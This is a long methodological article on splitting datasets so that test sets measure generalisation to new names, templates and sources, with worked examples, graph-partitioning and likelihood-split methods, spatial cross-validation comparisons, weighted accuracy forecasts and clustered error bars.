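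Some things have to stay in the training data because the model has no other way to learn them. In *Benchmarking Long-tail Generalization with Likelihood Splits*, Godbole and Jia (2022) re-split Spider, a dataset of questions and SQL queries. They swapped examples between the training and test sets until every basic element of the test queries appeared at least once in training, so that the test would not require function names the model had never seen.

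### Matching different forms of a name

The travel generator records which city it puts in each sentence. Collected text has no such record, so someone has to find the names and then work out which ones refer to the same thing. A program that only compares strings would treat "Bombay" and "Mumbai" as different cities and could put one in the training data and the other in the test set.

Aperstein and colleagues solved this with Wikidata, a public database of people, places and other things. A language model extracted each name from their interview transcripts and gave the title of the matching Wikipedia article. A program looked up the Wikidata identifier for that title, and the researchers split the data by identifier. Wikidata also supplied up to ten aliases for each entity, which they used to check that no text still contained the name it was supposed to hide. The check removed only 25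 of 25,161 texts, but it could easily have missed some, because 48.8% of the entities had no alias in the database. A search for exact strings also misses misspellings and nicknames.

The opposite problem arises when one name refers to several things. Gupta, Boleda and Padó (2018), in *Instantiation*, built a dataset of pairs such as (Mumbai, city). When an entity had several names, they used the longest, because "Washington" can be a person, a state or a city, while "George Washington" is almost always the president. Some names stayed ambiguous, such as William Gilbert, which belongs to both a poet and a physicist.

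When a developer is unsure whether two items are the same, it is safer to merge them. Merging them by mistake only keeps some examples together unnecessarily, but if she treats one city as two, it can end up in both training and test, and the score may be too high.

### Keeping linked examples together

If each example contains one name, she can sort the examples by name and assign each name to a side. This gets harder when examples contain several names. Suppose travel requests give both an origin and a destination:

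- Porto to Lisbon
- Lisbon to Oslo
- Oslo to Tbilisi
- Windhoek to Nairobi

The first and third requests have no city in common, but the second shares Lisbon with one and Oslo with the other. All three must therefore go on the same side of the split, while the fourth can go on either side.

A program can find such groups by starting with every example in its own group. For each name, it then merges all the groups that contain that name. Mathematicians call the resulting groups connected components. The developer then assigns whole groups to training, validation and test. She places the largest first so that she can use the small ones to get close to the sizes she wants.

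*When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses this method for a benchmark on the memory of AI agents. The benchmark draws on simulated customer-service conversations, in which the same customer or order can appear in several tasks. Splitting by task alone would have left 6 airline and 71 retail identifiers in more than one set. The researchers therefore linked conversations that shared a task, user, reservation, order, account, phone number or email address, and kept each linked group in a single set. This gave 30 conversations for training, 10 for validation and 10 for the test. They then made 14 variants of each conversation and kept them all in that conversation's set.

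They did not link conversations that shared only generic example identities or values that the simulator uses everywhere. If every conversation contained the same placeholder phone number, counting it as a link would make the program merge them all into one group. The travel developer would have the same problem if she counted dates as names.

Each source, such as a website, customer or case file, also goes entirely to one side of the split. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Decision Models*, describe a classifier for legal documents at Softplan, whose platform processes court files. They removed duplicates and split the documents by court case, so no case appeared on more than one side. Removing duplicates first also matters when whole datasets serve as sources. In Fomin's collection, treating each copied prompt as a link would have merged datasets that otherwise had little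 in common.

### When one group contains nearly everything

Chains of shared names often connect almost the whole dataset. If 1,000 requests each name two of 200 cities at random, each city appears in about ten requests, and the chain almost certainly reaches every city. All the requests then form one group, which can't be split without losing some of the data.

The usual solution is to divide the names into two sets and discard every example that contains names from both. To discard as few examples as possible, the developer can treat the names as points in a graph, draw a line between two names for each example that contains both, and look for a division that few lines cross.

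The Kernighan–Lin algorithm is an established method for this. It starts with any division of the points into two equal halves. For each point, it calculates D, the number of lines to the other half minus the number of lines within its own half. Swapping point a with point b from the other half reduces the number of crossing lines by

gain = D(a) + D(b) − 2 · (number of lines between a and b)

The last term is there because a line between a and b still crosses after the swap. The algorithm makes the swap with the largest gain, locks both points and updates the D values of the rest. It continues until it has locked every point, even if some swaps make the division worse. It then keeps the swaps up to the point where the total gain was highest and undoes the rest. It repeats this procedure until a round brings no improvement.

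For example, a dataset might contain seven requests, each connecting two of six cities. Three connect Lisbon, Porto and Faro with one another, three connect Oslo, Bergen and Stavanger with one another, and one goes from Lisbon to Oslo. If the algorithm starts with Lisbon, Porto and Oslo in one half, four requests cross between the halves. Oslo has two requests to the other half and one within its own, so its D is 1. Faro has two requests to the other half and none within its own, so its D is 2. No request connects Oslo and Faro directly, so swapping them reduces the number of crossing requests by 3, leaving only the one from Lisbon to Oslo. The developer discards that request and keeps the other six.

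The algorithm doesn't guarantee the best division, and different starting points can give different results, so it is worth running several times.

Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *RankAlign*, used it on pairs such as (bee, insect), where the second word names a category. They made three splits of the same dataset:

| Split | Training pairs | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 3,000 | 1,000 |
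| No shared category names | 3,013 | 1,005 |
| No shared words at all (Kernighan–Lin) | 2,676 | 419 |

The second split reserved 10 of the 44 category names, picked by hand, for the test. It kept "tool", "garden tool" and "kitchen tool" together, so the training data had no close relatives of the test categories. No pairs had to be discarded, because each pair has only one category. If the third split started from the whole dataset of 4,018 pairs, it lost 923 of them, or 23%. The test set shrank by more than half, which raises the standard error of an 80% score from 1.3 to 2.0 percentage points.

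That loss is still smaller than in the hypernym dataset of Shwartz and colleagues, which kept only 40% of its pairs. But the algorithm saves data by keeping related names together, so the two sides can differ in subject as well as in names. In the example above, one side contains only Portuguese cities and the other only Norwegian ones.

A stricter split doesn't always lower the score by much. The RankAlign method trains a model so that the answers it is more likely to generate are also the ones it is more likely to confirm. With Gemma 2 2B, the correlation between these two likelihoods was 0.94 on the random split and 0.93 on the split with no words shared between training and test. With ordinary fine-tuning, it was 0.87 and 0.82. The untrained model scored 0.76 on both tests, which suggests they were about equally hard. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore seems to have depended more on familiar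 words, although it also had fewer words to learn from on the stricter split.

Gupta and colleagues used 83 small test sets instead of one large one. For each test set, they removed every training and validation pair that shared a name with it, so if George Washington appeared in the test set, he was absent from the training data. Each small test set excluded few names, so they kept 90% of the training data on average. But each test set needs its own training run, which takes little compute for a small classifier but may take too much for a fine-tuned language model.

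Before accepting either drawback, the developer should check whether both names in an example need to be new. If users often ask for flights from a familiar city to an unfamiliar one, for example, she can hold out destinations only. She then needs to discard examples only if the held-out cities also occur as origins.

### The travel data in four cells

The 10,000 travel sentences, which name one city each, also form a single group if she holds out both cities and templates, because every city occurs with many templates. She doesn't need an algorithm to cut it. She picks 40 of the 200 cities and 8 of the 40 templates at random. This gives four cells, with about these numbers of sentences:

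| | 32 training templates | 8 held-out templates |
|---|---|---|
| 160 training cities | 6,400 | 1,600 |
| 40 held-out cities | 1,600 | 400 |

In the cell with 400 sentences, both the names and the templates are new. A strict split would discard the two cells with 1,600 sentences, since each mixes training and held-out parts, but they make useful tests. The city-list model would fail on the cell with new names, and the template-slot model would fail on the cell with new templates. Both models would fail on the 400 sentences.

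For comparison, she also needs a test on familiar requests, so she sets aside 800 sentences from the first cell. That leaves 5,600 for training and validation.

Validation sentences need their own cities and templates, because otherwise tuning favours memorisation, as Shwartz and colleagues found. Godbole and Jia separated the harder examples from the training data and divided them at random between validation and test. This made the two sets similar in difficulty, but doing the same with the travel data would put the same 40 cities in both. The developer therefore reserves another 20 cities and 4 templates from the first cell for validation. Of the cell's 6,400 sentences, 1,500 contain at least one of these and 4,900 contain none. She takes the 800 familiar test sentences from the 4,900, so that the model will have trained on all their cities and templates, and trains on the other 4,100.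 After choosing her settings, she can train again on all 5,600 non-test sentences before running the tests.

The number of held-out templates matters more than the number of sentences made from them. If the model handles all 8 held-out templates perfectly, it could still fail on up to 31% of templates in general, by the same 5% criterion as before (0.69^8 ≈ 0.05). Generating another thousand sentences from the same 8 templates would not lower that 31% limit.

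### Dividing the ingredients before generating

A developer who generates her own data can avoid discarding sentences by dividing the cities and templates first, then running the generator separately for each cell. She can make 10,000 training sentences from 160 cities and 32 templates, and as many sentences as she wants for each of the other cells.

Antunes and colleagues did this on a larger scale. Besides the document classifier, they were developing a small model that reads a court communication and decides, among other things, which unit of an organisation should handle it. They wrote lists of themes, words, text templates, evidence phrases and fictitious organisations, and split each list into four parts, for training, validation, threshold selection and testing. They didn't allow an item or its paraphrases to appear in more than one part. For each communication, the generator first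 chooses the facts, such as the responsible unit, the type of legal act and the deadline. Fixed rules then derive the correct answers from those facts, and the generator writes the text last, using material from only one part.

They also replaced 30% of the option names with meaningless codes, so the model had to rely on the descriptions. On four organisation charts from the selection part, the model found the right unit for 37.6% of 165 communications, compared with 15.2% for a word-matching search.

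Generated data can contain mistakes that make a test too easy or unfair, and the project has a check for each of several kinds:

- Shortcuts. A classifier that sees only surface features, such as the length of the text or the presence of a phrase, must not predict the answers better than chance. To find out what chance looks like, a tester can shuffle the answers many times and train the classifier on each shuffled version. The researchers also plant shortcuts on purpose to make sure that the check detects them.
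- Legitimate clues. If the institution isn't a party to a lawsuit, that is a valid reason to decide that the case doesn't concern it. The check allows such a feature for that one decision. Among examples that share the feature, the other metadata must not give the answer away, but the text must.
- Ambiguous templates. A classifier trained on the training part must recognise the type of legal act in every template of the other parts. If it takes an appeal for a payment, someone rewrites the template.
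- Telltale words. Phrases that express an important fact, such as a fine, vary within the training part and are new in the other parts. No word may point to one answer in one part and to the opposite answer in another.
- Leaks. The lists must not contain the name or acronym of any real unit, and their similarity to the real descriptions has an upper limit.

The check on ambiguous templates removes unclear test items, but it also removes wording that is clear to people but difficult for the classifier, which real users may well produce. The remaining templates could therefore be easier than real requests. The held-out lists also come from the same process as the training lists. Antunes and colleagues drafted them with the help of a language model, and no legal expert had reviewed them. They acknowledge that their checks can't guarantee realism. Similarly, if the travel developer writes all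 40 templates in one afternoon, the 8 she holds out will probably sound like the other 32.

### Splitting text without marked names

Some datasets have no marked names, templates or sources. Godbole and Jia proposed a split that needs none of these. A language model rates how probable each text is, the least probable texts go to validation and test, and the rest go to training. The score of a text is

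s = Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the language model gives to each word (or piece of a word) after the ones before it. Unusual names and phrases lower the score.

They used GPT-2, either unmodified or fine-tuned on the dataset. A fine-tuned model would assign too high a probability to the texts it was trained on, so they divided the data into three parts and scored each part with a model fine-tuned on the other two.

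Long texts also get low scores, because every word adds a negative number. If each word has a typical probability of 0.1, a sentence of 16 words scores 16 · ln 0.1 = −36.8. An odd sentence of 8 words with a typical probability of 0.02 scores −31.3, so the long, ordinary sentence would go into the test set first. Godbole and Jia therefore made a second version, grouping texts by length and taking the lowest-scoring texts from each group. Dividing each score by the number of words overcorrected and filled the test set with short texts.

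The table shows accuracy in percent for three datasets. In SNLI, the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. BoolQ consists of yes/no questions about a passage. For the last column, the researchers trained on the improbable texts and tested on the probable ones.

| Dataset and model | Random | Improbable texts in test | Same, adjusted for length | Reversed |
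|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider, T5-base | 78.6 | 66.0 | 71.3 | 83.9 |
| SNLI, ELECTRA-large | 91.0 | 82.6 | 81.6 | 96.7 |
| BoolQ, ELECTRA-large | 85.5 | 82.6 | 82.1 | 85.8 |

The reversed split differs from its training data just as much, yet accuracy was at least as high as on the random split. The loss therefore comes from having to handle rare text, not just from the difference. Some of the loss comes from items that are also hard for people. On SNLI, human accuracy fell from 88.7% to 83.6%, while ELECTRA-large lost 8.4 points. Holding out query patterns in Spider lowered T5's accuracy further, to 60.1%. These models are several years old, so a current model may lose more or less.

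The choice of language model also affects the split. When the researchers used a larger version of GPT-2 to split Spider, 16% of the evaluation examples changed, and T5's accuracy was 61.8% instead of 66.0%.

A likelihood split can put the same name in both the training and test sets. On Spider, its test set had a larger share of rare words than those of random splits, but "Lisbon" could still occur in both. Like the distance-based splits that Søgaard and colleagues tried, it makes the test harder without showing which kind of novelty caused the errors. It is a reasonable addition when names, templates and sources aren't marked in the data, but a poor substitute for a list of held-out cities if the developer can make one.

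### Testing the split before using it

Mistakes can slip in between planning a split and saving the files, so the developer should check the finished files. For each unit that she held out, the set of values in training and the set in the test must have nothing in common:

cities in training ∩ cities in the new-city test = ∅

The same must be true of templates in the new-template test, and of every held-out unit in the validation data. Zhan and colleagues ran an audit of this kind on their agent-memory benchmark and found no real identifier that appeared on two sides of the split. The developer should compare identifiers as well as names, and then search the training text for every alias of a held-out city. The search will also find sentences that mention a held-out city without having it as the answer, and she has to decide under the mention rule whether to remove them. To test the program,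 she can add one forbidden sentence to a copy of the training file and see whether the program reports it.

Next, she can train a simple classifier on word counts and run it on each test. If the classifier chooses only among the cities in its training data, it must score 0 on the held-out cities. Any higher score means there is a leak, like the one Chakraborty and colleagues found in ToolBench.

The result is harder to interpret when the training and test data share the same categories. In the legal-document project, Antunes and colleagues compared their fine-tuned model with a word-count classifier on 9,092 test documents. The reference labels came from a language model already in use, so the scores measure agreement with that model. The fine-tuned model agreed on 91.2% of documents and the word-count classifier on 90.2%, even though no court case appeared in both the training and test data.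 The word-count classifier's high score isn't necessarily a sign of a leak, because judgments and appeals use different standard phrases in any case file. But the overall score hardly shows what fine-tuning added. The difference is clear only for rare document types. On the eleven types with 1 to 50 test documents, the fine-tuned model had an average F1 of 0.75, compared with 0.37 for the word-count classifier.

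The last check is for data from several sources. The developer labels each example with its source, trains a classifier to predict the source from the text, and compares its accuracy on held-out examples with the share of examples that come from the largest source. She then calculates how often she would get the task itself right by always choosing the most common answer in each source. If the classifier can identify the sources and the sources predict the answers, as in Fomin's collection of prompts, a shortcut is likely. She can then collect examples of the missing answers for each source, or at least test on a source the model hasn't trained on. If all the sources have the same mix of answers, knowing the source doesn't help a model with the task.

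A similar classifier can show whether the split changed more than she intended. She replaces every city with a placeholder, takes equal numbers of sentences from the training set and the new-city test, and trains a classifier to tell them apart. For the travel data, its accuracy on sentences it wasn't trained on should be about 50%, because only the cities differ. For the Portuguese and Norwegian cities that the graph cut separated, its accuracy might be higher, because words like "beach" and "ski" could also distinguish the two sets. The change of subject, as well as the new names, could then lower the model's test score.

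## How hard the split should be and how to report the result

A test in which every city and every template is new can mislead the travel developer as badly as a random one. If most users ask for familiar cities in familiar wording, her model's score on the 400 hardest sentences will greatly underestimate how well it performs in deployment. The most distant split that Søgaard and colleagues tried also underestimated performance on emoji prediction.

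### Familiar words in new pairs

Shwartz and colleagues built a lexical split for their word pairs but kept the random split as their primary dataset. They argue that a deployed model has usually seen one or both words of a new pair in other pairs. If the training data shows that "animal" is usually a category name, the model can use that to judge new pairs containing "animal". A lexical split removes this advantage, even though the model would have it in deployment.

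A developer can check this by counting. If one word in five is new to the model and the two words in a pair are independent, both words are familiar in 0.8² = 64% of pairs, exactly one is new in 32%, and both are new in 4%. A lexical split measures accuracy only on pairs where both words are new.

Vulić, Gerz and colleagues (2016), in *HyperLex*, repeat the argument and conclude that a dataset should come with both a random and a lexical split. People rated each of their 2,616 word pairs for how far the first word is a type of the second. The two test sets differ in more than how familiar their words are. Verbs make up 17% of the pairs in the random test and 26% in the lexical test. A formula based on word frequency, which learns nothing from the training pairs, had a correlation with the human ratings of 0.30 on the random test and 0.20 on the lexical test. For a formula based on WordNet,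 the correlation was 0.21 on the random test and 0.26 on the lexical test. Reporting both scores is better than reporting one, but neither measures how often users will use new words.

### The same dispute about maps

Environmental scientists have debated this question in more detail. They train models on places where someone has measured, say, forest mass, and predict the rest of the map from satellite and climate data. Neighbouring places tend to be alike, so a random test point often closely resembles a training point, as a test sentence about Lisbon does. Spatial cross-validation avoids this by holding out whole regions or by excluding training points within some distance of the test point.

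The choice of split can change the conclusion about a model. *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026) cites a study of central African forests in which the model explained between 14% and 53% of the variation in forest mass, depending on the evaluation method.

Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, tested the methods on part of the Amazon. They treated an existing forest map as the truth, so they could calculate a model's real error over the whole area. They trained each model on 500 points, chosen in one of three ways, and repeated each version 500 times.

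Random cross-validation came close to the real error when the points were spread over the whole area, but it was too optimistic when they were clustered. The two spatial methods were too pessimistic in all three cases. One of them ignored training points within 350 km of each test point, on a map only 928 km across, so it tested the model far from its training data even though much of the map was close to that data. Wadoux and colleagues conclude that the only sound estimate comes from a separate random sample of the map, in which every place has a known chance of selection.

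### Matching the distances

Such a sample is often too expensive or impossible to collect. Milà, Mateu and colleagues (2022), in *Nearest neighbour distance matching leave-one-out cross-validation for map validation*, proposed a split that reproduces the distances the model will face in use. Their version holds out one point at a time, which is slow. Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues (2024), in *kNNDM CV*, adapted it to hold out groups of points, called folds, and cut the time for 4,000 clustered points from 4.8 days to 1.2 minutes. Their method has five steps:

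1. For each place where the model will make a prediction, find the distance to the nearest training point. Let G_use(r) be the share of places that have a training point within distance r.
2. Find the distance from each training point to its nearest neighbour in the training data. If a statistical test gives no sign that these distances are shorter than those in step 1, use a random split and stop.
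3. Otherwise, group neighbouring training points into clusters and merge the clusters into folds. Try this with up to 100 different numbers of clusters. A few large clusters give long distances between test and training points, and many small ones come close to a random split.
4. For each candidate split, find the distance from every test point to the nearest point still in training. Let G_test(r) be the share of test points that have one within r.
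5. Keep the candidate with the smallest W = ∫ |G_test(r) − G_use(r)| dr.

W is the Wasserstein distance, which Søgaard and colleagues used for the opposite purpose, to push training and test data apart.

In simulations on a map of the Iberian Peninsula, the matched split gave reasonably reliable estimates for all five arrangements of training points. A closer match also meant a better estimate, with W accounting for at least 60% of the variation in how far the estimates were off. In their 2026 paper, Linnenbrink and colleagues repeated the Amazon experiment and found the matched split reliable there too, with one exception. When the model had to predict a region without any training points, even the matched split was too optimistic. They advise researchers to claim accuracy only for places that resemble the training data closely enough. (The people who developed the method also ran these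 tests, so an independent check would be welcome.)

### What matching would need for text

A mapmaker knows from the start which places the model has to cover, but the travel developer would need a sample of real requests, though it wouldn't have to be labelled. She would also need a way to measure the distance between texts, which has no obvious unit like kilometres.

As a crude measure, she could count the new parts in a request: 0 if the city and template are both familiar, 1 if one is new and 2 if both are. Suppose 60% of real requests have no new parts, 35% have one and 5% have two.

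| | No new part | One new part | Two new parts | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real requests | 60% | 35% | 5% | – |
| Random split | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.45 |
| Strict split | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1.55 |
| Matched split | 60% | 35% | 5% | 0 |

By this measure, the random split is much closer to deployment than the strict one, which supports the objection from Shwartz and colleagues. But a single distance can't distinguish a new city from a new template. Suppose the model gets 62% of requests right when only the city is new and 90% when only the template is new. A matched test could fill its middle column, which holds 35% of the requests, entirely with new cities or entirely with new templates. W would be 0 either way, but the model's scores on the two tests would differ by 0.35 × 28 = 9.8 points.

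Matching also can't produce distances that the data doesn't contain, such as wording unlike any of the 40 templates.

### When a random split is the right test

A random split needs no correction if the training data is a random sample of what the model will receive. In a generated dataset, this can be true of names if the list is closed and stable, like an airline's 200 destinations or the abbreviations of the US states. The developer should find out what keeps the list closed. A menu limits users to the cities on it, but if they type the city, some will ask for ones the airline doesn't serve, and the model has to handle those requests too. The developer should also find out who can add to the list, because the test becomes incomplete when the airline adds a destination.

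The wording of requests is rarely limited to a fixed set in the same way, so she should still hold out templates. The score on a random split of logged requests is also a reasonable forecast as long as the traffic stays the same, and if she marks the test requests that name new cities, she can score them separately.

### A score for each cell

Linnenbrink and colleagues mention weighting as an alternative to matching. Weighting is easier for the travel data because the developer already has a test for each of the four combinations of old and new. She multiplies the accuracy on each test by that combination's share of real requests and adds the results. This extends the earlier formula for seen and unseen requests from two groups to four.

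| | Accuracy | Share of real requests | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| City and template familiar | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.600 |
| New city | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.124 |
| New template | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.135 |
| City and template new | 0.52 | 0.05 | 0.026 |
| All requests | | 1.00 | 0.885 |

The forecast is 88.5%, whereas the random test alone would have given 100% and the strict test 52%. Pooling all the test sentences would also be a mistake, because the result would depend on how many sentences she happened to generate for each cell. With 800 familiar sentences, 1,600 in each of the two mixed cells and 400 in the last, the model gets 3,440 of 4,400 right, or 78%.

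Her report should give the four accuracies, the number of sentences, cities and templates used to measure each, and the source and date of the shares. Another agency can then substitute its own shares. If its customers prefer unusual destinations and its shares are 0.30, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.20, in the order of the table, the same model's forecast accuracy is 74.2%.

Which of two systems scores higher can also depend on the shares. Chakraborty and colleagues tried a remedy for crowding, where notes about familiar tools push new tools off the list of candidates. They kept the notes in a separate index, filled three of the five candidate places from the tool descriptions and left the other two for notes. With a retriever fine-tuned on other tools, accuracy on held-out tools rose from 68.7% with descriptions alone to 72.3% with the notes added. On the remaining requests, it fell from 70.6% to 67.6%.

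If u is the share of requests for tools that nobody has used, including the notes gains 3.6 · u points and loses 3.0 · (1 − u). The gain and loss are equal at u = 3.0 / 6.6, or about 45%. If these small differences hold up, an organisation where new tools are rare should leave the notes out.

### A benchmark that mixes seen and unseen queries

A benchmark can also mix familiar and new material in a single test. *TrustSQL* (Lee, Chay and colleagues, 2024) does this for systems that turn questions into database queries. It compares queries by structure, meaning the operations, tables and columns without the particular values. For three of its four datasets, it removes 40% of the structures from the training data. Half of these appear only in the validation set and half only in the test set, so tuning on the validation set doesn't reveal the test's new structures. The test contains 80% of all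 structures, and a quarter of those are new. In the fourth dataset, every structure in the test is new.

This is closer to deployment than an all-or-nothing split, but the designers chose the proportions without measuring them in real traffic. The main results also combine seen and unseen structures in a single score. A fine-tuned T5 model answered 72.6% of the answerable questions about university courses correctly. If a quarter of those questions had new structures, the model could have got 97% of the familiar ones right and none of the new ones, or 63% of the familiar ones and all of the new ones.

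Lee and colleagues also let a system decline to answer, because half of the test questions have no valid query. A correct query or a justified refusal earns 1 point, an unnecessary refusal earns 0, and a wrong answer loses c points. With c = 10, the travel model would average 0.885 − 10 × 0.115 = −0.27, which is worse than refusing every request.

With separate scores, the developer could consider having the model decline all requests for unlisted cities. It would then average 0.60 + 0.15 × (0.90 − 10 × 0.10) = 0.59. This only works if something other than the model, such as a search for place names, can recognise those requests. A developer who saw only the overall accuracy of 88.5% would have had no reason to try it.

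### Error bars when many items share a city

The 62% for new cities comes from 1,600 sentences. If they were independent, the 95% margin would be

1.96 · √(0.62 · 0.38 / 1,600) = 0.024

or ±2.4 points. But the sentences contain only 40 cities, with about 40 sentences each. If the model gets every sentence about Windhoek wrong, the fortieth one adds nothing to what the first one showed. In the extreme case, where each city is wholly right or wholly wrong, the test amounts to 40 observations, and the margin is 1.96 · √(0.62 · 0.38 / 40) = 0.15, or ±15 points.

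Most models will fall somewhere between these extremes. Statisticians describe the difference with the design effect, the factor by which such grouping increases the variance:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) · ρ

Here m is the number of sentences per city, and ρ measures how similar the results within a city are. ρ is 0 if they are no more alike than results for different cities, and 1 if all the results within each city are the same. The margin grows with the square root of the design effect.

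| ρ | Design effect | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | ±2.4 points |
| 0.1 | 4.9 | ±5.3 points |
| 0.3 | 12.7 | ±8.5 points |
| 1 | 40 | ±15 points |

Even a weak similarity more than doubles the margin. The developer can calculate a clustered standard error directly, without guessing ρ. She subtracts the average accuracy from each result (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and adds up the differences within each city to get that city's sum, S. The standard error is √(ΣS²) / n, where n is the number of sentences. If errors within a city are unrelated, the positive and negative differences largely cancel and the sums stay small.

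Another method is to resample whole groups. Chakraborty and colleagues resampled by tool to get the interval around their 5.6-point estimate of the effect of exposure. Their test has 309 requests for 172 tools, or about 1.8 per tool, so grouping could widen a margin by a factor of only about √1.8 = 1.3. In the travel test, the factor can be as high as √40 = 6.3.

More sentences about the same 40 cities would hardly help. With 160 held-out cities and 10 sentences for each, the test would be the same size, but the worst-case margin would fall from 15 to 7.5 points. She can take the extra cities from an atlas instead of her list of 200. Templates are a bigger problem, because the 90% for new templates comes from only 8 of them. If each template were wholly right or wrong, the same formula would give a margin of ±21 points, which would put the upper limit above 100%. The formula is unreliable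 with so few groups, so she would do better to list the result for each template.

These margins also affect the 88.5% forecast. New cities make up 20% of requests, so a 15-point uncertainty in that cell alone adds 3 points of uncertainty to the forecast.

### When held-out cities stop being held out

A developer who tries 20 versions of a model and keeps the one that scores best on the 40 held-out cities has used those cities to develop the model, even though none of them is in the training data. The winning score is probably inflated. Li and colleagues tested their phone models on further examples because of this risk. Linnenbrink and colleagues warn about it in environmental research, where most studies choose their models by cross-validation and many report that score as the accuracy of the final map. They recommend a separate test set, split by the same logic as the data used to choose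 the model.

Shared names make the problem worse. Suppose all 20 versions have a true accuracy of 62% on new cities and each version's errors are independent of the others'. The best of the 20 then scores about 1.9 standard errors too high on average. With 1,600 independent sentences, the standard error is 1.2 points, so the best version would score about 64%. If each version gets either all of a city's sentences right or all of them wrong, the standard error is 7.7 points and the best version would score about 76%. Different versions' errors are rarely that independent, so the real inflation would be smaller.

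The developer can avoid this by making all her choices on the validation cities and running the final test once. If she does change the model after seeing the test results, she should say how many versions she tested. If she sees that the model fails on Windhoek and adds Windhoek sentences to the training data, that counts as a change too, and she needs to replace Windhoek in the test with a city that isn't in the training data.

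### Checking the forecast against real requests

The weighted forecast depends on the four shares and on the assumption that her generated sentences are as hard as real requests of the same kind. After release, she can check both by labelling a few hundred requests. Wadoux and colleagues' argument about maps also applies here, so she has to draw the requests at random from all traffic. A collection of complaints would contain far too many errors.

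Suppose she labels 400 requests and gets this result:

| | Forecast accuracy | Requests | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| City and template familiar | 1.00 | 240 | 238 |
| New city | 0.62 | 80 | 50 |
| New template | 0.90 | 60 | 30 |
| City and template new | 0.52 | 20 | 6 |
| All requests | 0.885 | 400 | 324 |

The measured accuracy is 81%, with a margin of about 4 points, so the forecast was probably too high. The shares are exactly as she assumed, and the score for new cities is about right. The error comes mainly from wording. Her 8 held-out templates were evidently easier than the phrases people use, so she should collect some of those phrases before adding more cities. If the accuracies had matched and the shares had not, she would only have needed to recalculate the weighted average.

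She can also learn more from the same 400 labels. A request's cell depends only on its city and wording, so she can sort the traffic into cells first, label 100 random requests from each, and weight each cell's accuracy by its share of traffic. If the forecast accuracies were right, the margin for overall accuracy would be about 2.2 points, compared with 3.1 for a simple random sample. She would also have 100 labeled requests with both a new city and new wording, instead of 20.
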